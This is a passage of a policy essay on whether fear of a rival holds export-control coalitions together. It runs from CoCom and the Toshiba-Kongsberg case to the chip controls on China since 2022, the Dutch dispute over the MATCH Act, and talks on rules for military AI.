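European governments told their companies to ignore the American pipeline sanctions. The United States punished some of the companies that did so, but Reagan withdrew the sanctions in November 1982, less than five months after extending them. The dispute barely affected the Soviet Union. The American threats failed because the companies' own governments supported them.

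Twenty years earlier, similar pressure had worked on one ally. In November 1962 the United States asked its NATO allies to stop selling wide steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline. West Germany made its companies cancel signed contracts. Britain ignored the request, Italy and Japan were also willing to sell, and the pipeline opened about a year late. The OTA attributes West German compliance to greater American leverage over Bonn. All these governments had just faced the prospect of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, but only West Germany, the most dependent on American protection, gave way.

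Europeans still feared the Soviet Union during the 1982 pipeline dispute. Several of the governments involved were preparing to accept new American nuclear missiles on their territory, and all of them were negotiating tighter CoCom controls. The National Academies panel found that nobody in the alliance seriously disputed the danger of letting the Soviet Union acquire advanced Western technology with military uses. It credited this agreement for CoCom's revival despite a recession and the uproar over the pipeline. European governments were willing to refuse semiconductor equipment because they could see how it helped the Soviet army, but they did not see a gas pipeline that way, and American alarm about Poland did not persuade them.

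### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

Even when governments agreed about the danger, their companies did not always act on it. In April 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union four milling machines that could shape ship propellers nine metres across. The machines cost $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied computerised controls for them.

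The companies disguised the sale. They gave the Japanese trade ministry papers for a simpler model that CoCom allowed, supposedly for a civilian electricity project. Galeev and Sastry report that the Norwegian trade ministry listed Kongsberg's equipment as spare parts for a civilian plant. The suppliers kept adjusting the software at the Soviet site until 1984. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, where they helped make quieter submarine propellers, which made the submarines much harder for NATO to track.

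Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests. Lind and Mastanduno, drawing on Mastanduno's history of CoCom, *Economic Containment* (1992), report that the company changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling the Soviet Union similar equipment in violation of CoCom rules. This resembles the free-rider problem between governments, since Toshiba's refusal prevented less harm once French companies were selling the equipment. But a company bears little of the military danger itself, so it mainly weighs profit against the chance of punishment, and the French sales suggested that chance was small.

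Toshiba had an obvious interest in naming the French company Forest Line as a possible earlier seller, because it was trying to protect $2.3 billion of business in the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. But Norwegian police also found that Forest Line and several other European companies had conspired to divert sensitive technology, according to *U.S. Probing Illegal Exports to Soviet Union*, in the same newspaper. The French government did not help its case by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the permitted level, that détente was then "in vogue," and that CoCom "did not work very well."

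The police investigation suggested that cheating was common. A Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices through other countries between 1974 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. Norway had more reason than most members to worry about quiet submarines, because it bordered the Soviet Union and Soviet submarines sailed past its coast from their northern bases. Yet a company owned by the Norwegian state was helping to build them. A government's fear had no effect on such sales unless the government also checked its exporters' paperwork.

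The Toshiba scandal broke in 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* recounts that American politicians smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer for the cameras and that a Japanese court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives. Congress pressed for sanctions against the companies, but the Reagan administration preferred to help Japan and Norway strengthen their controls, according to a government paper in the CIA's archive. Galeev and Sastry call this the only case of evasion to which the United States responded strongly, and they attribute the response partly to American anxiety about Japanese economic competition. Congress might have been more lenient if Toshiba had sold fewer televisions and computers in the United States.

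Japan then became much stricter. Nearly three years after the scandal, the National Academies described its controls as far more rigorous and visible than ever before. By then Communist governments in Eastern Europe were falling and the Soviet threat was fading, so fear of the Soviet Union cannot explain why Japan's enforcement was strictest at that point. Fear of losing the American market explains the timing much better.

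### Did the embargo work?

Galeev and Sastry argue that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes," despite constant complaints at the time. The West kept its technological lead throughout the Cold War. Lind and Mastanduno cite Philip Hanson's study of Soviet technology, which concluded that the embargo "probably" slowed Soviet military development. They also cite a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

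There is also plenty of evidence that technology leaked. By the early 1980s, around 1,000 KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology, some of them from the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. Using documents leaked by a Soviet intelligence officer, the Pentagon estimated that such efforts had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. These figures are hard to reconcile with Mountain's. Both sets came from a department that wanted strict controls, and they are probably best read as informed guesses.

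The Soviet economy also wasted much of the technology it obtained. Galeev and Sastry found that a truck factory, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all compete for the same IBM computer. Managers had little reason to risk missing their production quotas by trying new methods. The Soviet Union might therefore have fallen behind even if it could have bought freely, which makes it very hard to say how much of the Western lead was due to CoCom. Lind and Mastanduno give more weight to Soviet inefficiency than to the embargo, and expect China to make better use of the technology it obtains.

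Leaks do not necessarily show that members lacked the will to enforce the embargo, because even a very frightened government can fail to catch spies. In 1982 the deputy director of the CIA said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Approved exceptions are better evidence of declining resolve, because governments chose to allow them. So are repeated violations by a company whose government never investigates.

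### What kept the members in

CoCom weakened quickly once its members stopped fearing an attack. In June 1990 the United States agreed to replace the list of restricted industrial goods with a much shorter one. Mastanduno writes that the United States agreed mainly because it feared cooperation would otherwise collapse. When Soviet forces cracked down in Lithuania early in 1991, the United States delayed the negotiations, but the members adopted the shorter list that May. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and the members ended CoCom in March 1994.

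CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, also has a common control list, but it names no target, and Russia is one of its 42 members. The lists and meetings continued after the Soviet threat ended, but members can no longer veto each other's sales, and each government decides for itself whether to sell a listed item. This roughly fits the idea that an institution can preserve habits of cooperation, but its members need a shared danger to keep accepting each other's vetoes.

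American military protection explains why CoCom lasted better than American aid does, since most of the aid ended decades before the embargo did. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* argues that American leverage came partly from allied trust in security guarantees. This leverage also depends on fear, because a guarantee matters little to a country that expects no attack. The same leverage could make a member comply with controls it thought pointless, as West Germany seems to have done in 1962.

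The low cost of membership must have helped as well. Executives told the OTA that even without CoCom they would not have sold much more to the Soviet Union, which had few goods to offer in return and was difficult to do business with. Soviet poverty therefore kept the forgone trade (g) small, so moderate fear could outweigh it for decades. But a cost that stayed low throughout cannot explain why the members tightened the embargo in 1950 and 1980 and loosened it in 1954 and 1990. Changes in the perceived threat fit those dates much better.

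CoCom's flexibility may have mattered as much as any of these. No member ever left, not even France, which withdrew from NATO's integrated military command. One French official told the OTA, "When the real interests of a country are concerned, CoCom doesn't matter." A government that could get an exception, or overlook its companies' sales, had little reason to leave. If the United States had insisted on strict enforcement during détente, some members might well have left.

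CoCom's long life is therefore good evidence that fear can keep an embargo in place when it costs little, but weak evidence that fear keeps enforcement strict. The measures of strictness also conflict. During the 1970s the embargo list stayed almost the same length while the value of exceptions multiplied, and neither measure included the milling devices that Kongsberg's subsidiary was selling to the Soviet Union.

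## Has fear of Chinese AI held the chip-control coalition together since 2022?

CoCom's members gave up little trade with the Soviet bloc. The states that now restrict chipmaking technology have much more to lose, because China is one of the largest markets for nearly every company involved. Yet none of them has left the coalition in four years, and the Netherlands still blocks sales of its most advanced machines to China. Fear of China is part of the reason, but American pressure secured much of the allies' cooperation. The United States also allows sales of some AI chips to China again, even though it warns about Chinese AI more than any of its allies do.

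### From the first controls to Pax Silica

On 7 October 2022 the US government began requiring licences for exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines used to make advanced chips, before its allies had agreed to anything. American toolmakers lost Chinese orders that Dutch and Japanese competitors could still fill, so they too wanted the allies to adopt similar controls.

The three governments reached their private understanding in January 2023. According to a former US official, the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress." Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for its more advanced immersion DUV machines in September. Neither country's rules named China. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, told parliament that the controls would keep Dutch goods out of unwanted military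 uses, prevent strategic dependence and preserve the country's technological lead. The Dutch government could therefore cite its own security reasons, even if it would not have acted on them without American pressure.

The United States kept tightening its chip controls until January 2025. In October 2023 it restricted chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the first limits. It also claimed authority over two older ASML machines, the 1970i and 1980i, bound for advanced Chinese factories. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory and extended its controls over foreign equipment, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let eighteen close allies buy AI chips freely and capped purchases by about 120 other countries. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, two days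 before companies had to comply, arguing that it burdened American companies and offended the countries facing caps.

That withdrawal left the restrictions on China in place, but the administration soon began to loosen those too. It stopped sales of the H20, a weakened chip Nvidia made for China, in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and arranged in August to take 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

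Under a rule in force since January 2026, the Commerce Department reviews applications to sell Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China case by case, where it previously presumed refusal. Exporters must show that American customers will still have enough chips, and shipments to China may not exceed half of what a company sells in the United States. The department still refuses to license Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

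In November 2026 the administration tightened other chip controls. Its new rule restricts chip sales to data centres that outside companies run abroad and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The government now treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, so Chinese companies need a licence to rent large numbers of them overseas.

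In December 2025 the United States had also launched Pax Silica, an alliance that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI to reduce members' reliance on China. The Netherlands and the European Commission joined Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia as members on 23 June 2026, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The Dutch had attended the launch but waited to sign alongside European partners. Members give up little, because Pax Silica helps them supply one another without obliging them to turn away Chinese customers. Membership is therefore weak evidence that they would enforce an expensive limit.

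### What each supplier fears and what it sells

Lind and Mastanduno argue that the partners' heavy trade with China makes export controls harder to coordinate now than they were under CoCom. But trade cannot be the only factor, because among the five main suppliers, the countries that sell more to China do not consistently enforce the controls less.

| Supplier | Official view of China | Exposure to China | Main actions |
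|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Its main strategic competitor | 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025 | Began the controls; has licensed H20 and H200 sales since 2025 |
| Taiwan | A threat to its existence | About 32% of exports in 2024, including those to Hong Kong | Put Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC on its export blacklist in June 2025 |
| Japan | "The greatest strategic challenge" (2022 security strategy) | Around 40% of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2025 | Licences for 23 types of equipment since July 2023 |
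| Netherlands | The greatest threat to its economic security (intelligence service, 2023) | 29% of ASML's sales in 2025 | No EUV sales since 2019; licences for immersion DUV since 2023 |
| South Korea | "A key partner" (2022 Indo-Pacific strategy) | About a fifth of exports; Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in China | Has relied mainly on American rules and sought exemptions from them |

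Taiwan and South Korea make the most useful comparison. Taiwan blacklisted China's leading chip companies, while South Korea negotiated permission for Samsung and SK Hynix to keep supplying their Chinese factories with American tools. Both sell a great deal to China and depend on the United States for their defence, so neither trade nor American leverage easily explains this difference. China threatens to take Taiwan by force, while South Korea worries most about North Korea and remembers the Chinese boycotts that followed its 2016 decision to host an American missile-defence system.

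Fear of Chinese AI would explain that difference well, but Taiwan may have had another reason for its blacklist. In late 2024, investigators found processors made by TSMC inside Huawei's AI chips, which exposed TSMC to American penalties. The Taiwanese government therefore had reason to reassure Washington as well as to hinder China.

Japan's behavior also supports the idea that nearby countries enforce controls more willingly. Tokyo Electron relies on China for a larger share of its sales than ASML does, yet Japan adopted a longer list of controlled equipment than the Netherlands did and has quarrelled less publicly with Washington over the controls. In mid-November 2026, Japan signed a declaration with the United States, Britain and seven other countries on protecting AI supply chains. The signatories were concerned that hostile actors could gain military and intelligence advantages from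 key technologies, according to Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026).

The Netherlands is the pivotal supplier with the least direct military reason to worry about China, so by the rule for a single member, it should be the first to find enforcement too expensive. Its intelligence services do take China seriously, and in 2024 they disclosed that Chinese state hackers had broken into a Dutch military network in 2023. But spying on Dutch companies and soldiers is a different danger from Chinese military AI, and a government can respond to it by improving security at home while still selling lithography machines to China.

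The Netherlands also has more sales to China at stake than when it joined. China accounted for about 14 percent of ASML's sales in 2022 and 36 percent in 2024, as Chinese chipmakers rushed to buy the older machines they could still get. The share fell to 29.1 percent in 2025, or €9.52 billion, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense* (Chen, 2026), a Global Times article that draws on the company's annual report. ASML expects 20 percent in 2026, which is still above the level when the Dutch first agreed to cooperate. Controls on the most advanced machines had helped create a large trade in older ones, and the United States now wants the Dutch to give up much of that trade too.

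### The MATCH Act

Senators from both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. The bill would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American restrictions to their equipment itself. The bill would thus end the special treatment that the Netherlands and Japan received in 2024.

The bill's effect on maintenance may matter as much to ASML as its effect on new sales. Lithography machines need frequent repairs, spare parts and software updates, and ASML earned €8.19 billion from service and upgrades worldwide in 2025, according to Chen. Cutting off service would reduce what Chinese factories can make with the machines they already own. In the earlier rule, this would raise q, the share of the danger that Dutch enforcement removes, because no other company can readily maintain ASML's machines.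 It would also raise g, the trade forgone.

Gore-Langton reports that the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad estimated the machines the bill targets at about a fifth of ASML's expected revenue for 2026. ASML expects all its business in China to bring in about the same amount, so that is probably the most it would lose.

Dutch ministers have fought the bill for months. In June Sjoerdsma went to Washington to argue against it. This was the second Dutch ministerial visit on the subject in a short time, and he came away mainly irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). He signed the Pax Silica declaration on the same trip, as part of the same strategy. The cabinet hoped that appearing to be a reliable partner would persuade Congress that existing Dutch controls were enough.

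The argument became more urgent in November, when American lawmakers were negotiating to attach the bill to the annual defence act. On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill went "way too far". He said that if it became law, the Dutch government would ask the American administration not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, citing Reuters).

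Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of POLITICO's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Germany has an obvious stake, since the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with essential parts. Portugal has no comparable company to protect, so its support probably owes more to European solidarity or dislike of American methods.

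Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the US MATCH Act's chip restrictions "extremely unwise" on 2 December, beside President Macron in Paris (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2026). He has since announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

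Congress has moved in the other direction. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the defence package. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), he was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed. Negotiators softened the maintenance provision, possibly in response to European protests. The earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the new one would require it to get American permission. Congress had not voted on the package at the start of December.

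If the bill passes, Dutch compliance will be little evidence of Dutch fear of Chinese AI. ASML could lose the business whatever the Dutch government did, and adopting the American controls would at least leave Dutch officials in charge of the licences.

Dutch statements and actions before the vote are therefore better evidence. They resemble the European reaction to the American pipeline sanctions of 1982, except that European governments now broadly accept that the goods can be a military danger.

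### What the allies object to

Hardly any European official has publicly denied that China's access to advanced chips is a security problem. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said on 30 November that the EU shared the goal of preventing misuse of technology that threatens "our common security". He added that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", a remark that Chen and Xinhua both quote. He also said there was "no leakage" from Europe's existing controls.

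The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, made a similar point in Beijing on 25 November, saying that the Netherlands wanted to make its own decisions on export controls, according to a Reuters report that Chen cites. Sjoerdsma described opposition to the bill as a matter of national interest, and his main aim was to get the bill removed from the defence act, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the government cited sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML when it formally rejected the bill in November.

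Sovereignty has mattered in practice as well as in speeches. The Dutch government was willing to restrict ASML's 1970i and 1980i lithography machines when it could issue the licences itself. The United States claimed authority over the machines in 2023, and in September 2024 the Dutch brought them under their own licensing. ASML expected no effect on its revenue.

Resentment at American methods cannot fully explain current Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act. If the Netherlands accepted the bill's aims and objected only to the pressure, it could adopt similar controls on its own. Instead, it has told Congress that existing controls are sufficient. The most likely reason is economic cost. Nicole Maes, a Dutch member of parliament, called the bill disastrous for ASML and therefore for the Dutch economy, according to Xinhua. Ministers have good reason to talk more about sovereignty than about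 sales, since sovereignty appeals to allies with no financial stake in ASML.

Dutch members of parliament also dispute whether stricter controls would work, arguing in a letter to the US Congress that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological advantage it was supposed to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). A government can hold this view and still fear Chinese AI.

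The allies accept the threat in general terms but disagree about how many more controls it justifies. Fear has been enough for the Dutch to block exports of EUV machines to China and require licences for the better DUV machines. But so far they have not been willing to risk most of ASML's remaining business there unless the United States compels them.

### When the most worried state sells

The United States is demanding a larger sacrifice from the Netherlands while licensing H200 sales to Chinese companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, pressed his staff to approve those sales faster. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin,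 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Licensed chip sales grew that autumn. At the rate of the quarter to late October, Nvidia's would come to nearly $10 billion over a year, close to what ASML earns in China. Nvidia has since stopped shipping, so its actual sales will be lower, but the American government was prepared to permit sales on that scale. A Dutch minister could fairly ask why American companies may sell finished AI chips to China if the danger requires a ban on repairing Dutch machines.

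There is a reasonable case for selling China older chips while denying it the means to make its own. A chip loses much of its value within a few years, but a lithography machine can make chips for decades, so this policy could keep China dependent on American technology. Jensen Huang made part of this case in testimony on 3 December. He told senators that America "must win the global AI competition", that the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology, and that American buyers should get the most advanced chips first (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). The race narrative can thus support a policy that lets Nvidia sell chips to China but requires ASML to give up sales of machines.

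The American government is also divided. Senate Democrats pressed Trump over export controls as he met Xi in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Many Republicans in Congress want stricter limits than the president does. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills in the defence package, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act, also in the package, would require companies to track where exported chips end up.

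Both parties in Congress support these measures, which suggests that the alarm is real and widely shared. At the hearing on 3 December, Scott said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). But the president, not Congress, has to negotiate with China over soybeans, tariffs and minerals, and he has treated chips as something he can trade.

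Commercial interests have also shaped Congress's decisions. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence package. Senator Jim Banks, its sponsor, said Nvidia had spent $5 million on the campaign, according to Faisal. The same fear of China was present in Washington in 2025 and 2026, but in 2026 Nvidia was in the middle of a smuggling scandal and had much less influence.

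### Rare earths and the cost of retaliation

China can make enforcement more expensive by withholding goods that the coalition needs. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. It also dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, which some semiconductors require. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their rules on DUV machines, China announced that it would require licences to export those two metals. In December 2024 it banned their export to the United States, one day after the American controls on high-bandwidth memory.

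The largest confrontation came in the autumn of 2025. At the end of September the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. On 9 October China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, and that it would look especially closely at exports for advanced chips. At the end of October the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

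That bargain is strong evidence that a fearful government still weighs economic harm. The United States paused an export control, a measure it usually justifies on national security grounds, because China had found a way to halt American factories. It approved H200 sales about six weeks later. A link is plausible, although Nvidia had been asking for the sales anyway. Jiji Press reports that by November 2026 the Trump administration was complaining that China had not eased its rare-earth restrictions enough.

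On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports of chips finished at Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers around the world ran short within weeks. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. A ban on servicing ASML's machines in China could cause much worse shortages, because Chinese factories use them to make ordinary chips for customers everywhere.

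Over a longer period, Chinese retaliation can instead strengthen support for the controls. A government that has seen China cut off supplies may consider it more dangerous, and so have more reason to keep technology from it. Pax Silica is partly a response to that experience. If its members find other sources of minerals, China will have less power to punish them, and they will risk less by enforcing the controls. But new mines and refineries take years to build, and China can refuse an export licence in a day.

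### Smuggling and Chinese adaptation

Enforcing the controls also achieves less if the chips reach China anyway. Huang told the Senate committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said that Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, in June 2025 after inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of its boxes. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them.

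The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An Nvidia H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so if all the chips were H100s, there would be about a million of them. Smuggling is hard to measure, so the estimate could be far off, but even a quarter of that number would be a serious failure of enforcement.

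The failure seems to be mainly American, since the chips are American designs and American officials must decide who may buy them and check that they stay where they should. Lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled the Megaspeed investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). As with the Toshiba sale in the 1980s, a government's alarm about a rival did not ensure that anyone checked the exporters closely.

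The scandal has brought tighter enforcement, as one would expect if fear mattered. The new rule on data centres took effect on 19 November, and companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or end Chinese customers' access. Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can locate its chips. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. Part of the cost will fall on third countries such as Malaysia, which hosts many data centres and has little fear of Chinese AI.

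China's own progress poses a more lasting problem. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, more advanced than many American officials had thought China could produce in quantity. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine had not yet made working chips, and people involved thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. The Chinese government has also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips so that Huawei and others will have customers.

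The two sides of the MATCH Act dispute draw opposite conclusions from this progress. SMIC made its 7-nanometre chips with immersion DUV machines, which American lawmakers take as proof that the coalition left a gap and should close it. ASML and the Dutch parliament argue that closing the gap will give Chinese toolmakers the whole domestic market and a strong incentive to improve. Both could be right, since a stricter ban could hold China back for several years and leave it more independent afterwards. A government would accept that trade-off if it expects the most dangerous AI systems to appear soon, but might not if it expects a long competition. Allies who are equally afraid of Chinese AI could therefore divide over timing.

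### The controls that have lasted

The strongest evidence that fear has held the coalition together comes from EUV machines. The Netherlands has refused to let ASML ship one to China since 2019. That refusal has lasted through four Dutch cabinets, two of them led by Mark Rutte, and three American administrations, despite China's repeated complaints, its curbs on gallium and the dispute over Nexperia. In June 2026 an American official alleged that an advanced ASML machine had reached China, but the company firmly denied it and nobody has published evidence for the claim.

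The Dutch have also gone further than they first promised. They tightened their rules in September 2024 and again in April 2025, when they began requiring licences for more types of measuring and inspection equipment. They did not respond to the American sales of H20s and H200s by offering China EUV machines. If they had been enforcing the controls only to keep pace with Washington, one might have expected them to ask to relax some of their own rules.

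American pressure remains a possible explanation, because the United States has never relaxed its position on lithography. Officials in the first Trump administration lobbied the Dutch hard to stop the original EUV sale, before anyone worried much about large AI models. Habit may also have helped the policy survive. A Dutch minister who allowed a sale now would have to defend a change that almost nobody in parliament has asked for.

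Another possible explanation is that the ban on selling EUV machines to China costs the Netherlands little, because ASML can sell nearly every one it makes to customers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. That explanation had a modest test in October 2024, when ASML reported new orders worth less than half of what analysts had expected and its share price fell by about 16 percent in a day. The Dutch government kept the ban and announced further controls three months later, although no American law forced it to. The test was modest because a single bad quarter hurts a company less than losing most of its Chinese business would.

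## Do fears of military AI and of losing control of AI bind rivals as well as allies?

The Dutch ban on selling EUV machines to China limits what Chinese companies can build and what ASML can earn. Neither the ban nor the other chip controls in force since 2022 limit the AI that the Netherlands and its allies develop. Fear might also persuade a government to restrain its own companies and armed forces, depending on what it is afraid of.

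| Fear | Limit it supports | Whom the limit binds | Reason for a state to limit itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the race | Denial of chips and chipmaking tools | The rival, and allies who must refuse sales | None for a state that expects to win; some for one that expects to lose |
| A rival's military AI | Denial of chips with military uses, or shared rules on how armies use AI | The rival alone under denial; both armies under shared rules | Weak, because the same fear is a reason to arm |
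| Loss of control | Limits on training or running the most dangerous systems | Every developer, including the state's own companies | Strong, if the state believes in the danger and expects others to stop too |

### The leader in a race has no reason to stop

A government that fears losing the AI race cares about the gap between itself and its rival. A limit that slowed both sides equally would cost the leader money without changing the gap, so the leader wants limits that apply only to the rival. It needs its allies to take part because they sell what the rival lacks. The same fear works against limits at home, as when American AI companies cited China while asking Washington for lighter regulation.

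A state that expects to lose an arms race has more reason to accept a mutual limit. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to hold their battleship fleets to a ratio of 5:5:3. Britain accepted equality with the United States largely because it could not afford a building race. The treaty held for more than a decade, until Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave.

China has less to lose than the United States from a mutual limit on AI today. American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones, so a ban on the largest training runs would hold them back more. China could favour such a ban without worrying about AI safety, which makes Chinese calls for restraint harder to interpret.

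### Fear of a rival's weapons is also a reason to arm

A government that fears Chinese military AI can withhold chips from China and also build better weapons of its own. The United States has done both. In August 2023, ten months after the first chip controls, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of drones and other autonomous systems within two years. Officials said it would offset China's advantage in numbers. Chinese planners may conclude from the chip controls that the United States means to keep their army weak, and may respond to Replicator by building more drones, which would add to American alarm.

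This cycle helps a coalition that denies technology to a rival, because it keeps renewing the fear behind the controls, but it also discourages states from limiting their own forces. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because they feared a Russian attack and Russia had never joined. The same fear led Poland and the Baltic states to press for tougher sanctions on Russia.

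Rivals can still share a fear of military AI when the danger is an accident. Software that mistakes an exercise for an attack could start a war that neither government wanted. That risk gives a state some reason to want people in charge of its own weapons as well as its rival's. Governments have held several rounds of talks to try to agree on rules that would reduce it.

| Arrangement | What it asks of states | Major powers that accepted it | Enforcement |
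|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM summit, The Hague, February 2023 | Responsible military use of AI, in general terms | United States and China | None |
| REAIM summit, Seoul, September 2024 | Principles for military AI, including human control of decisions on nuclear weapons | United States, but not China | None |
| REAIM summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | Twenty principles, including human responsibility, testing and training | Neither | None |
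| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Eleven guiding principles (2019) | United States, China and Russia | None |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions, by the American account | United States and China | None; no published text |

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). In the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), the centre's director, Thomas Greminger, credits the two countries with declarations that endorse human control over critical military technologies. Support for the declarations has shrunk, however. About 60 states endorsed each of the first two, but in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States joined China in declining. Russia has stayed outside the process, and the hosts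 did not invite it to the first summit.

Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described the problem at A Coruña as a prisoner's dilemma. He said governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries press ahead. This fits the idea that fear of a rival's weapons undermines self-restraint, but there are other explanations for the American refusal. Delegates blamed poor relations between the United States and Europe, and the Trump administration had already declined to sign a more general declaration on AI in Paris in 2025.

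The refusals here are more informative than the signatures. None of the three documents is binding or provides for inspections, so a government could sign while giving up almost nothing. A government that still refused probably objected to the idea of limits or to associating with the other signatories.

The UN talks have gone on longer and have also produced no binding rule. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and in 2019 they agreed on principles that include human responsibility for decisions to use weapons. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a stronger text. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. The United States supported the first General Assembly resolution on the subject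 in 2023 but voted against the 2025 resolution, as did Russia.

A state can also support a ban that doesn't restrict the weapons it wants. In 2018 Chinese diplomats backed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. They defined these narrowly as weapons that, among other features, nobody could stop after launch and that kept learning beyond what people expected. Few armies want such a weapon, so the ban would affect almost no real drones. American policy is flexible in a different way, because a 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but lets officials decide what is appropriate.

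### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His broadest description of the commitment covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, while his narrowest covered only the launch of a "major military operation". Under the narrowest version, a commander who had ordered an operation could then let software choose every target.

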